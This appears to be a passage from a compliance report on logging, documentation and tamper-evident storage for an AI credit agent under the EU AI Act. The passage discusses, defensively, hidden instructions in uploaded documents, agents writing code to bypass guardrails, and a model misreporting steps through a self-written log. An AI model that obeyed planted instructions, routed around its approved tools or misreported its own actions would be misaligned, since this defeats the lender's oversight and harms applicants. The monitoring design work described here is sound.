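The lender can easily check an agent's documentation by comparing the prompt and list of tools in the file with those the harness actually sent to the model. If the request for A-17 included a fifth tool, somebody added it without updating the documentation. The lender could run this comparison automatically on every release, and a supervisor could repeat it on a handful of logged applications.

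### When a change becomes a substantial modification

The lender will change the agent often and must update the file each time. AESIA recommends recording each change with its date, the new version, the reason, test results from before and after, and the parts of the documentation it affects. In its example, a provider speeds up the employee-promotion system after two large customers complain. The provider has to revise the component list, the user instructions, the architecture diagram and the test procedures, even though the change seems purely technical.

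A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4) of the Act if it undergoes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A lender that launches before December 2027 and hopes to stay outside the high-risk duties also needs to judge whether a change meets this definition, because recital 177 treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

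A better way to judge an edit than by its size is to check whether the tests and risk assessment on file still support what the lender claims about the agent. The lender could rewrite ten pages of instructions on the layout of letters without affecting compliance, but deleting the one sentence about settled defaults could affect everyone who has one.

When the lender rewords a prompt, it can usually judge whether the change is substantial by repeating its tests. If the results stay within the limits it set earlier, the change probably isn't. Whether a new tool is a substantial change depends on what the tool can do. Replacing the credit bureau's lookup service with an equivalent one from the same bureau probably changes little, but a tool that searches applicants' social media would bring in new data and new risks of discrimination. A tool that lets the agent approve loans that previously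 went to staff would also add risk, because it removes a safeguard. Extending the agent to setting insurance premiums would change its purpose.

A new model is the hardest case because nearly all the evidence in the file on accuracy, robustness and bias comes from the old one. It seems prudent to treat an unplanned replacement as a substantial modification unless a full set of tests shows otherwise. The definition applies no matter who makes the change, so if the supplier alters the model under the same name, the lender may be running a substantially modified system without knowing it.

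Planning can prevent much of this trouble. Item 2(f) of Annex IV covers changes that the provider determines in advance. The lender could write there that it expects to adopt newer versions of the same supplier's model, and list the tests each version must pass, the limits and who approves the result. It could then reasonably argue that these updates aren't substantial modifications, because the general definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned in its assessment. Article 43(4) expressly protects such changes only for systems that continue to learn in use, which the credit agent's model doesn't do. A statement that the lender may use any model would be too broad to count as a plan.

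AESIA's guide is less helpful here because it treats 2(f) as a place for scheduled updates and has providers repeat the same information under point 6, which covers changes made over the system's life. The lender should keep the two separate, because only a plan written before the conformity assessment, not a later description, can show that the lender foresaw a change.

Small changes can also add up. After fifty edits to the prompt, each harmless on its own, the agent may behave quite differently from the one the lender assessed. The lender should therefore compare every release with the last version that went through a conformity assessment, as well as with the previous release. The Commission may eventually settle some of these questions, since EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification among the topics of planned guidelines.

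### The simplified form and the ten-year file

Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. The Omnibus extended this option, previously limited to small and medium-sized enterprises, to small mid-caps, which have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. Companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission "shall establish", and any outside body that carries out the conformity assessment must accept it.

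The Commission does not appear to have issued the form as of October 2026, though a small lender should check before it starts writing. The simpler route requires the form, so until the form exists, it is safer to draft the full Annex IV file. AESIA suggests that small companies assign each part to whoever did the work it describes, which should also make the file more accurate.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes into service. The documentation includes the technical documentation, the records of the quality management system, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessors. A lender subject to EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions keeps the technical documentation with the records it already holds under those rules. If a provider goes bankrupt, national law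 determines how the documentation stays available. One provider in AESIA's examples keeps backups in the cloud and deposits the access details with a notary for ten years.

The lender needs to keep old versions as well as the current one. If someone asks about A-17 in 2029, even a perfect description of release 9 will not help. The Act doesn't explain how the ten years run for a system that changes every month, so it would be sensible to count them separately for each release, from the day that release went into service. Keeping old prompts costs almost nothing because they are short text files.

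Buscemi and colleagues place log retention under Article 18 as well, but that article covers documents. The six-month minimum for logs comes from Article 19. A lender that kept its documents and logs only for the minimum periods could still show in 2030 what it had instructed the agent to do about settled defaults, but it would have long since deleted the record of what the agent read and did on A-17.

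## Choosing the events an agent must log

The lender can look up what its agent did on A-17 only if the system recorded it at the time. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed to record events, but lets the provider choose nearly all of the events.

### What Articles 12 and 13 require

The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to allow for the "automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. Automatic means the system itself writes the entries, so notes that a credit officer types up after a complaint don't count. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), "lifetime" runs from deployment to decommissioning, across all releases. Log entries therefore have to stay comparable as the agent changes. If release 3 recorded refusals as "decline" and release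 4 recorded them as "reject", a search for either word would miss part of the history.

The events must serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after release, and letting the deployer monitor the system in operation. The Act takes its definition of "risk" from EU product law and limits it to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A credit agent that refused women more often than men with the same finances would plausibly present such a risk. The log might reveal a possible substantial modification by showing that a different model had answered, or that someone had given the agent a new tool.

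A provider might monitor the refusal rate over months, while the deployer's staff need to know quickly if the affordability tool stops responding. The lender is both provider and deployer, so one log can serve both kinds of monitoring. A vendor that sold the agent would have to build a log that its customers could use.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the article prescribes no format or fields. It doesn't mention prompts, tool calls, sub-agents or reasoning. A credit agent could therefore comply with Article 12 even if its log didn't record why it refused anyone.

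Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the log. Help Net Security compares this to a technical integration guide. Suppose the lender's log contains the status "fallback", which means that the affordability tool failed and the agent used the income on the application form. Staff who don't know this may think the entry is routine, so the instructions should explain what the status means and what to do when it appears.

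### What the two draft standards add

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one ("prEN" marks a draft). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international committee does the technical groundwork and the European standard builds on it and maps it to the Act.

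Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, circulated the international draft for comment as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). It describes the possible parts of a log entry: a timestamp, an identifier for whatever generated the entry, an event code, the data and a severity level. It also groups triggers, the conditions that cause the system to write an entry, by whether they come from operation (such as a user's request or a software error), automated monitoring (such as the detection of possible bias) or human oversight.

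*EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises what the draft requires a log to contain. For an error, the log should record the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, whether the system notified the user, and how it recovered. These details are particularly useful for agents, because an agent can often work around a failed tool call and produce an answer that looks normal.

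The draft also requires the provider to justify in the technical documentation its criteria for logging events, and to specify what happens when logging fails, for example because the log's memory is full. The lender needs to decide whether the agent may keep refusing loans while it can't log the refusals. It seems better for the agent to stop, since an applicant can wait an hour and nobody can later reconstruct an unrecorded decision.

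CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If a lender's system made a decision without an affordability check, the missing check would count as an event, even though no component did anything that would normally produce a log entry. To detect the omission, the lender needs software that verifies whether the expected steps took place.

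The same draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the automatic logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For A-17, the lender would have to show that release 3.2 was running with the prompt and model on file, and that a loan of 12,000 euros to an individual was within the system's intended purpose. It could show this without knowing whether the default made any difference. The definition may change before the standard is final, but the drafters evidently don't treat Article 12 as a duty to explain individual decisions.

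Neither standard appears to have been published yet. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body, still lists the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project based on a final draft. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date, about six months before the high-risk duties start to apply to the credit agent.

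Under Article 40 of the Act, which the European Commission restates in its request to the standards bodies, authorities must presume that a system meets a requirement if it follows a harmonised standard on the subject. The presumption applies only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, so publication alone wouldn't settle whether the lender complies.

The only standard to have reached that stage is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, the presumption covers Article 17, on quality management systems. It doesn't cover Article 12, so the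 lender must make its own case that its log is adequate. The drafts are still a reasonable basis for that case, provided the lender doesn't claim the presumption.

### From the risk file to the log

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls risk "the primary driver" in choosing which events to detect and log. The lender can take each risk in its risk management file and ask what would happen in the system if it occurred. It then chooses the fields someone would need to recognise the problem, and decides what should trigger a log entry or an alert.

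| Risk in the lender's file | Event that would reveal it | Fields | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides without an affordability result | A decision with no successful affordability call before it | Status of each call, errors, retries, decision | Every decision, with an alert if the result is missing |
| An uploaded document contains hidden instructions | The agent requests an action that the application gives it no cause to take | Full text of the document, next tool request, result of the permission check | Every document, with an alert on a blocked request |
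| The supplier changes the model | A different version answers, or decisions on the nightly test applications shift | Model requested, model that answered, test results | Every model call and every nightly test |
| Staff approve the agent's proposals without reading them | A reviewer closes a case within seconds | Reviewer, opening and closing times, proposal, final decision | Every case that goes to staff |
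| The agent refuses people because of settled defaults | No single event | Any mention of a default in what the agent read, affordability result, decision | Every application, with a monthly comparison |

The procedure gives no clear answer for the risk in the last row, which may have affected A-17. Software can't log influence as an event, so the lender can only log the data needed for a comparison. If applicants with similar affordability results are refused more often when the summary mentions a settled default, the policy may be failing. The difference wouldn't prove this, since people with old defaults may differ in other ways, but the lender would know where to investigate.

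For this comparison, the lender needs to log approvals as well as refusals. A log of refusals alone would show how many refused applicants had a default, but the lender would have no figure for approved applicants to compare it with. The lender should also keep the full text of the summary, because a "default: yes/no" field is accurate only if a program read that text correctly.

The weakness of this procedure is that a risk file contains only the risks somebody has thought of. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft says in its introduction that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing the choice. It would be safer to log every step of every application and use the risk file to add fields and alerts. If each application produced 100 kilobytes of text, 2,000 applications a day would produce 200 megabytes, which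 is easy to store. The sensitivity of the data is a harder problem, and it affects how long the lender keeps the data and who can read it.

The international draft allows logging at different frequencies, such as more often during a cyberattack. That makes sense for a stream of sensor readings, where one reading is much like the next. But logging only one loan decision in ten would leave nine out of ten applicants without a record if they complained.

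### An event schema for agents

A log also needs a schema, a fixed set of event types and fields, so that software can search it. The lender can build on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. Its basic unit, the span, records one operation with its start, its end and its place in a trace. The project's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model requested, the model that responded, the agent, the tool and the tool call's identifier.

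A shared vocabulary lets the lender change monitoring tools without rewriting its log. But at least in their 2025 versions, the conventions made the content of prompts, tool arguments and tool results optional. A team that accepted the default settings could have a trace of A-17 that lacks the income figure.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a format that records more of the content. Both work for JFrog, which sells software-development tools, and they don't report on the system in operation. Their session log contains a timeline of events, such as the prompt, the chain of thought, a tool request with its arguments, and the agent's reply. It can also record both the model that the harness requested and the one that answered, which would help the lender notice an unannounced update.

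Their format links these session logs to an outcome through a signed statement, which also names an accountable owner and any human reviewers. Most of their examples concern code, where the outcome is a saved change to a program, but one concerns a customer-support case. For the lender, the outcome would be the decision on a numbered application. This link matters when an applicant complains, because they have a refusal letter but no session identifier.

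The proposal would need stricter rules for credit decisions, because it lets a log omit the model's name and the parent session. It also assumes that the harness can record the chain of thought, but the lender may receive only an encrypted copy. The schema below combines useful parts of both sources and adds what a credit decision needs.

| Event | Fields | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
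| Start of task | Trace identifier, application number, who or what started it, versions of the agent, harness and prompt, list of tools | Which configuration handled the application |
| Model call | Full prompt, model requested, model that answered, settings, full output, any reasoning text returned | What the model received and produced |
| Tool request | Call identifier, tool and version, full arguments, credentials used | What the agent tried to do |
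| Tool result | Same call identifier, full result or error, retries, data changed | What the tool did |
| Permission check | Rule, outcome, approver if any | Whether the agent was allowed to act, and who allowed it |
| Refusal to act | Action requested, who or what refused it, message returned | What the agent or the harness declined to do |
| Human intervention | Employee, information on the screen, action taken, time | What a reviewer saw and changed |
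| Delegation | Identifiers of parent and child tasks, receiving agent, instructions, permissions passed on | Who did which part of the work |
| End of task | Outcome, message sent, reason the run stopped | What the applicant received |

Every entry also needs its own identifier, a timestamp and the trace identifier. A refusal to act, as distinct from refusing a loan, occurs when the harness blocks a tool call or the model declines to make one. Neither leaves a record in the loan database, but a blocked request to change an applicant's bank details could be the first sign that a document contained hidden instructions.

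The lender must also decide where to capture these events. Kainan and Hershman describe three ways: subscribing to events that the harness emits, reading the harness's transcript, or placing a proxy between the agent and the services it calls. Each method captures only what reaches it, so a proxy on the connection to the model supplier would miss a call that the harness made directly to the affordability tool.

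They warn that a missing session doesn't count as a pass. The lender can look for gaps by comparing the log with records from other systems. If the loan database contains 2,000 decisions for a day and the log has 1,997 complete traces, three decisions need investigating. The lender can also compare the number of model calls in the log with the number the supplier billed for.

### Why delegation breaks a trace

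The credit agent has no sub-agents, but suppose the lender later adds a document agent to read bank statements. The document agent has its own prompt, makes its own model calls and writes its own log under a new session identifier. The main agent's log contains only its request and the reply. Spread over an eight-hour day, 2,000 applications come to about four a minute, so the document agent may well be working on several at once. An investigator therefore can't reliably tell from timestamps which of its sessions belonged to A-17, and might never find the mistake if the document agent had confused two applicants' statements.

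Shared identifiers solve this problem. The harness creates a trace identifier when an application arrives and attaches it to every delegated task and tool call. Each agent includes it in every log entry, along with a parent identifier for the event that started the agent's work. An investigator can then collect all records with A-17's trace identifier and use the parent identifiers to see which step led to which. The harness should attach both identifiers itself, because a model might copy one incorrectly.

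Tasks don't always form a simple tree. The document agent might summarise ten applicants' statements in one batch, giving one task ten parents. Kainan and Hershman's format can't represent this because it has only one field for a parent session. OpenTelemetry allows links between spans as well as parents, so the batch could link to all ten applications. If another company's tool discards the lender's identifier, the lender would have to record the tool's own request number and ask that company to keep it.

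Even a fully connected trace may not show who authorised an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and distinguishes two easily confused structures. A delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, from a person through the operator and its agents to a tool. For A-17, it would connect the lender to the agent and the agent to the decision tool. A provenance graph records where content came from and where it went. Here it would connect the bank statement to the summary, and the summary to the prompt that preceded the refusal.

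The lender needs both delegation and provenance records. An agent may hold valid credentials for the decision tool and still follow an instruction that an applicant hid in a document. The delegation record would look normal, and only the provenance record would lead to the document. Each delegation entry should therefore include the permissions passed on, and each prompt should include references to the sources of its parts.

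### Breakdowns between people and the agent

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that all of this can still miss the failures that matter, because many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the system, such as confusion about who decides or oversight that is documented but not practiced. The paper proposes logging when authority passes between person and system, how the system's declared role compares with its observed one, when oversight takes place, how people repair misunderstandings, what an answer is based on, and who is responsible for the final decision.

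It illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and with Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 case. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. A log of the chat would contain the wrong answer, but it wouldn't necessarily show who at the airline was responsible for such answers or whether anyone had a chance to correct them.

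Comparing declared and observed roles would help a lender whose agent officially only recommends refusals. Suppose staff confirm 995 of 1,000 recommendations, most within ten seconds. Every log entry would name an employee, even though the agent may in effect be making the decisions. A log of inputs and outputs alone wouldn't reveal this problem, because it wouldn't include how long each reviewer spent or what was on the screen.

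The argument is weaker as a reading of Article 12. The paper calls logs of system events "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI share. But the article requires a record of the people involved only for the verification of biometric matches. Legislators could have extended this requirement to credit or hiring and didn't. A supporter can reply that the list is only a minimum, and that a deployer can't monitor a system properly without knowing how staff use it. That seems right for some systems, but the duty would then depend on each system's risks rather than on one schema for all systems.

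Some of the proposed entries are also hard to record automatically. Software can log that a reviewer opened a file and changed a decision, but judging whether the reviewer misunderstood the agent, and later cleared up the misunderstanding, requires interpreting their conversation. The lender could use another model for this, but then the log would contain that model's interpretation alongside the events. The lender should mark such entries as inferred, and start by logging simpler facts about who reviewed what and for how long.

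### The log of A-17

The following entries are invented. Each would also include A-17's trace identifier and its own event identifier. In this version of the case, the affordability tool returns "marginal", and the lender's policy lets the agent either approve or decline after that result.

| Time and event | What the log contains | What the entry cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02, start of task | Application for 12,000 euros over 48 months, full form, release 3.2, prompt version 14, dated model name | Whether the applicant filled in the form correctly |
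| 10:14:06, bureau lookup | Applicant's identifier sent; two open loans returned, costing 610 euros a month, and no unpaid defaults | Whether the bureau's record is up to date |
| 10:14:09, affordability tool | Income of 2,450 euros, loan payments of 610 and living costs of 1,480 sent; 360 left each month for an instalment of 290, result "marginal" | Whether the agent treated "marginal" as a reason to refuse |
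| 10:14:13, statement summary | Summariser prompt version 6, full statements, full summary with one sentence about an old, settled default | Why the summariser included that sentence |
| 10:14:19, model call | Full prompt with all the results above; output requesting the decision "decline"; encrypted reasoning and no readable summary | Which part of the prompt led to "decline" |
| 10:14:19, permission check | Rule that the agent may decline marginal applications without approval; request allowed | Whether an employee would have decided differently |
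| 10:14:20, decision tool | "Decline" written to the loan database | Whether the agent would decline again on a second run |
| 10:14:22, end of task | Refusal letter sent to the applicant, with a copy on file | Whether the grounds in the letter are what produced the refusal |

An investigator could use these entries to recalculate the affordability result, compare the summary with the bank statements, and check that the agent ran the release and prompt on file.

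The order of events is weak evidence that the default led the agent to decline the application. The agent declined six seconds after it read about the default, but it reads a statement summary on every application, so the timing would be the same if it had ignored the default.

The lender could make the log look more complete by adding a "reason" field to the decision tool. For A-17, the model might write "insufficient affordability margin" in that field, but the lender would still need to find out whether the margin led to the refusal.

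## Storing logs so that they can be trusted and lawfully kept

If the applicant behind A-17 complains next year, the lender's log will help only if the entries still exist. The applicant will have little reason to believe them if the lender could have rewritten them. But the entries contain the applicant's income, debts and bank statements, which the lender can't keep forever just because they might be useful later.

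### How long to keep logs, and who may see them

Article 19 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, gives deployers the same duty, so one well-kept log satisfies both duties for the lender. Both provisions apply only to logs under the company's control, and both allow other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, to provide otherwise.

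Six months seems a short time to keep logs of credit decisions. A refused applicant might wait weeks for an explanation and then take months more to go to a supervisor or a court. The lender should find out how long applicants have to complain under national law and treat that as the appropriate period.

The lender also shouldn't rely on the model supplier's copy. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the company normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. OpenAI keeps no copy for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. If the lender's supplier had these terms, the lender's own log would be the only record of A-17 by the second month.

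Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation they hold under financial services law. This doesn't clearly exempt them from the six-month minimum. Under Article 17(4) of the Act, such institutions fulfil most of the duty to have a quality management system by following their financial rules, but Articles 19 and 26(6) contain no similar wording about logs. A bank would therefore be wise to keep its logs for six months or for whatever period its financial rules require, whichever is longer.

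Under Article 21, if a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over the documentation needed to show that the system complies, and give access to the logs under its control. The authority must treat what it receives as confidential. A provider outside the EU must empower its representative in the EU to give the same access. Article 26(12) gives deployers a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, but a supervisor could do little with a raw file of every event from the past six months, so the lender should be able to export the complete trace of one application, with an explanation of the codes in it.

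### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires a tamper-proof log, but the lender has a practical reason to protect it. The lender will often present the log in its own defence, to people who suspect it has something to hide.

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident, which means that changes to its entries can be detected, but it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common hash function). The same data always produces the same value, changing one character produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value.

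With each log entry, the software stores a hash that it calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

$$h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i))$$

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is the hash stored with it, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on its own entry and all earlier ones. The table shows this for four entries from A-17, using invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| i | Entry e(i) | Stored hash h(i) | Hash recalculated from the start after a change to e(2) |
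|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application for 12,000 euros arrives | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Affordability tool returns "marginal" | a904 | 3f6b |
| 3 | Model requests "decline" | 52d8 | e017 |
| 4 | Lender sends refusal letter | 0bf3 | 98ca |

Suppose an employee wants the refusal to look better justified and changes "marginal" to "insufficient" in the second entry. A checker who recalculates that entry's hash gets 3f6b, but the log contains a904. If the employee replaces the stored hash too, the second entry passes, but the third fails because its hash depends on the one before. The checker now gets e017, where the log has 52d8. If the employee replaces that hash as well, the fourth entry fails, and after its hash is also replaced, the whole log passes the check.

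So the chain alone offers no protection from someone who can rewrite all of it, because a computer can quickly recalculate the hashes and the forged chain will be as consistent as the original.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes the fourth entry along with its hash, the other three still fit together, because nothing in them depends on what came later. Deleting only the second or third entry would break the chain, but a log missing its last entry looks the same as one in which that event hasn't happened yet.

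Giving the latest hash to someone the employee can't influence, such as an outside auditor, exposes both kinds of tampering. If the auditor knows that entry 4 has the hash 0bf3, the forged chain fails because its fourth hash is 98ca, and the shortened one fails because it has no fourth entry. The auditor needs to keep only the 32-byte hash and its entry number. Entries written since the auditor last received a hash can still be forged, so a lender that sends one once a day leaves up to a day's entries unprotected.

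### Signatures and public logs

The lender can also have its recording software sign the latest hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't produce a new one. Without the private key, an intruder who got into the log database could calculate 98ca but couldn't sign it.

Signing protects less against the lender, which holds the key and could sign a rewritten log. A signature also doesn't show whether the latest entries have been removed. If someone substitutes yesterday's log for today's, its signature is still valid, and it looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about today's. Signatures work best when the lender also lodges the signed hash with an auditor, because it can't easily disown the hash afterwards.

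A hash chain is also slow to check, because the checker has to work through the entries in order. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records what agents do on people's own computers and uses a Merkle tree instead. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. To show that an entry belongs to the log, the lender supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recalculates the root. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the lender supplies 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total, which is the size Zhang reports.

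If the credit agent writes 40 entries per application, it produces 80,000 a day and 14.6 million in 183 days. Proving that any one of them is in the log takes at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The lender could therefore prove to a supervisor that the log contains an entry about A-17 without disclosing any other applicant's entries. A similar short proof shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's.

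Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, works this way. Outsiders can compare the roots they receive, so an operator who shows different histories to different people risks being caught. The lender could publish its roots every hour without publishing any log entries.

Zhang measured his system handling about 400 actions per second, and the credit agent would write fewer than three entries per second over an eight-hour day, so speed is not an obstacle. A larger weakness, which Zhang acknowledges, is that an administrator with full rights could stop the recorder, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. The system does not yet compare roots externally, so it protects the log from the agent but not from the computer's owner. In a complaint against a lender, that owner is the lender, whose tampering is the applicant's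 main worry.

### Why the recorder must be outside the agent's reach

None of these methods proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the credit bureau returned another person's debts, or a bug recorded "marginal" when the tool had returned "sufficient", the chain would preserve the mistake. The methods also don't prove that the log is complete, because an event that never reached the recorder has no number and leaves no gap in the chain. The lender therefore still needs to compare the log with the loan database.

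Whether a log can be trusted also depends on who or what writes the entries. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) discusses a similar problem with guardrails, the checks that developers build into an agent. Because these run inside the agent's own process, nobody can audit or enforce them independently of the agent, and an agent that can write code could in principle write some that bypasses them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its argument seems to apply equally to logging. If the lender gave its model a "write to log" tool and relied on it, the model could leave out a step or describe it wrongly, and the software would still hash whatever it wrote.

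The credit agent can't run code, so it has few ways to bypass its tools. An agent that can run code might write a small program that sends emails directly instead of through the approved email tool, as in an example from Kaptein and colleagues. A recorder built into the tool would miss those emails.

The lender can avoid this by sending all of the agent's traffic through a gateway, a separate program that logs each request before passing it on. Only the gateway holds the passwords for the bureau and the loan database, so the agent can't reach either without it. The gateway should write to storage through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The people who maintain the agent shouldn't control that account, since they may have the most to lose from an accurate log.

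### Personal data in the log

A log good enough to settle a complaint is also a detailed file on the applicant. Bank statements can show a payment to a clinic, a donation to a church and the names of relatives. The log is partly meant to protect applicants, but it creates another copy of their data that somebody could steal or misuse.

The Omnibus restates that data-protection law applies to personal data that companies process under the AI Act. The main such law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. From December 2027, the lender can cite the six-month duty as a reason to keep the agent's logs. It needs another reason, such as handling complaints, to keep logs before then or beyond the required period.

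The easiest way to store less data is to remove duplicates. If the harness resends the whole conversation with each request, as Codex does, a simple log could contain the same bank statement a dozen times. The lender can store the statement once and put a reference and a hash in the later entries, and an investigator can still reconstruct every prompt. The lender can also use the application number in place of the applicant's name.

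Redaction is riskier because it can remove evidence. Software could remove account numbers and relatives' names from an entry, but it has to do so before hashing the entry, because a later redaction would break the chain just as a forgery does. A rule that removed old debts to protect privacy would also delete the sentence about the settled default in A-17, leaving the lender with no evidence about what the investigator most needs to examine.

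Encryption with separate keys avoids much of this conflict. The lender encrypts the content of each application with a different key and stores the keys in another system. Staff who monitor tool failures don't need the keys, and an investigator can receive only the key to A-17. The log entry contains only a hash of the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the text and the key, which makes any forgotten backup of the text unreadable. The chain still passes its check because the hash hasn't changed. Without this arrangement, deleting one applicant's data would break the chain for all later applicants.

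Someone could also delete a key to destroy evidence, so it would be sensible to require two people for each deletion and to log it, including who ordered it and why.

The lender may want to use the log to test for discrimination, which can involve special categories of data under the GDPR, such as health or ethnic origin. A new Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of such data for high-risk systems only where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and where other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, must not pass it to other parties, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The lender therefore couldn't keep years of clinic payments in case someone proposes a study.

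### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit may require a company to suspend even a lawful deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles in AI systems, and other publishers joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs so that experts could analyse, among other things, how often it attributed false statements to them. OpenAI argued that preserving the logs would be disproportionate and contrary to its retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve them.

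A court ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Willison (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that this included supposedly temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI called the demand an overreach but failed to get the order overturned.

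The duty ended by agreement as of 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had listed.

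Demand for the logs continued after that duty ended. OpenAI also keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) explains. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders to hand over a de-identified sample of 20 million. He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March, Wang ordered the production of a further 88 million output logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

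The publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July. A lawyer for several of the newspapers accuses the company of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI denies violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the sanctions. The publishers are also still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

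The order could have affected a European lender that was not a party to the case. If the lender's agent had run on OpenAI's API in the summer of 2025 without a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI would have kept the agent's outputs for months, whatever the lender had told applicants about deletion. Before choosing a supplier, the lender should find out what the supplier keeps and whether it would give notice of such an order.

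The lender also needs a way to suspend scheduled deletions. If the applicant behind A-17 sues, the lender has to keep that application's text and key. Because each application has its own key, the lender can do this without keeping the other applicants' data for longer.

### Storage is cheap, but reading is not

Suppose each run of the credit agent produces 40 events of 2 kilobytes (kB) each, plus 15,000 tokens of reasoning at about 4 bytes per token. Suppose also that the supplier provides the reasoning in readable form.

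| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events per run | 40 × 2 kB | 80 kB |
| Reasoning per run | 15,000 × 4 bytes | 60 kB |
| Total per run | 80 kB + 60 kB | 140 kB |
| Total per day | 2,000 × 140 kB | 280 MB |
| Total in 183 days | 183 × 280 MB | About 51 GB |

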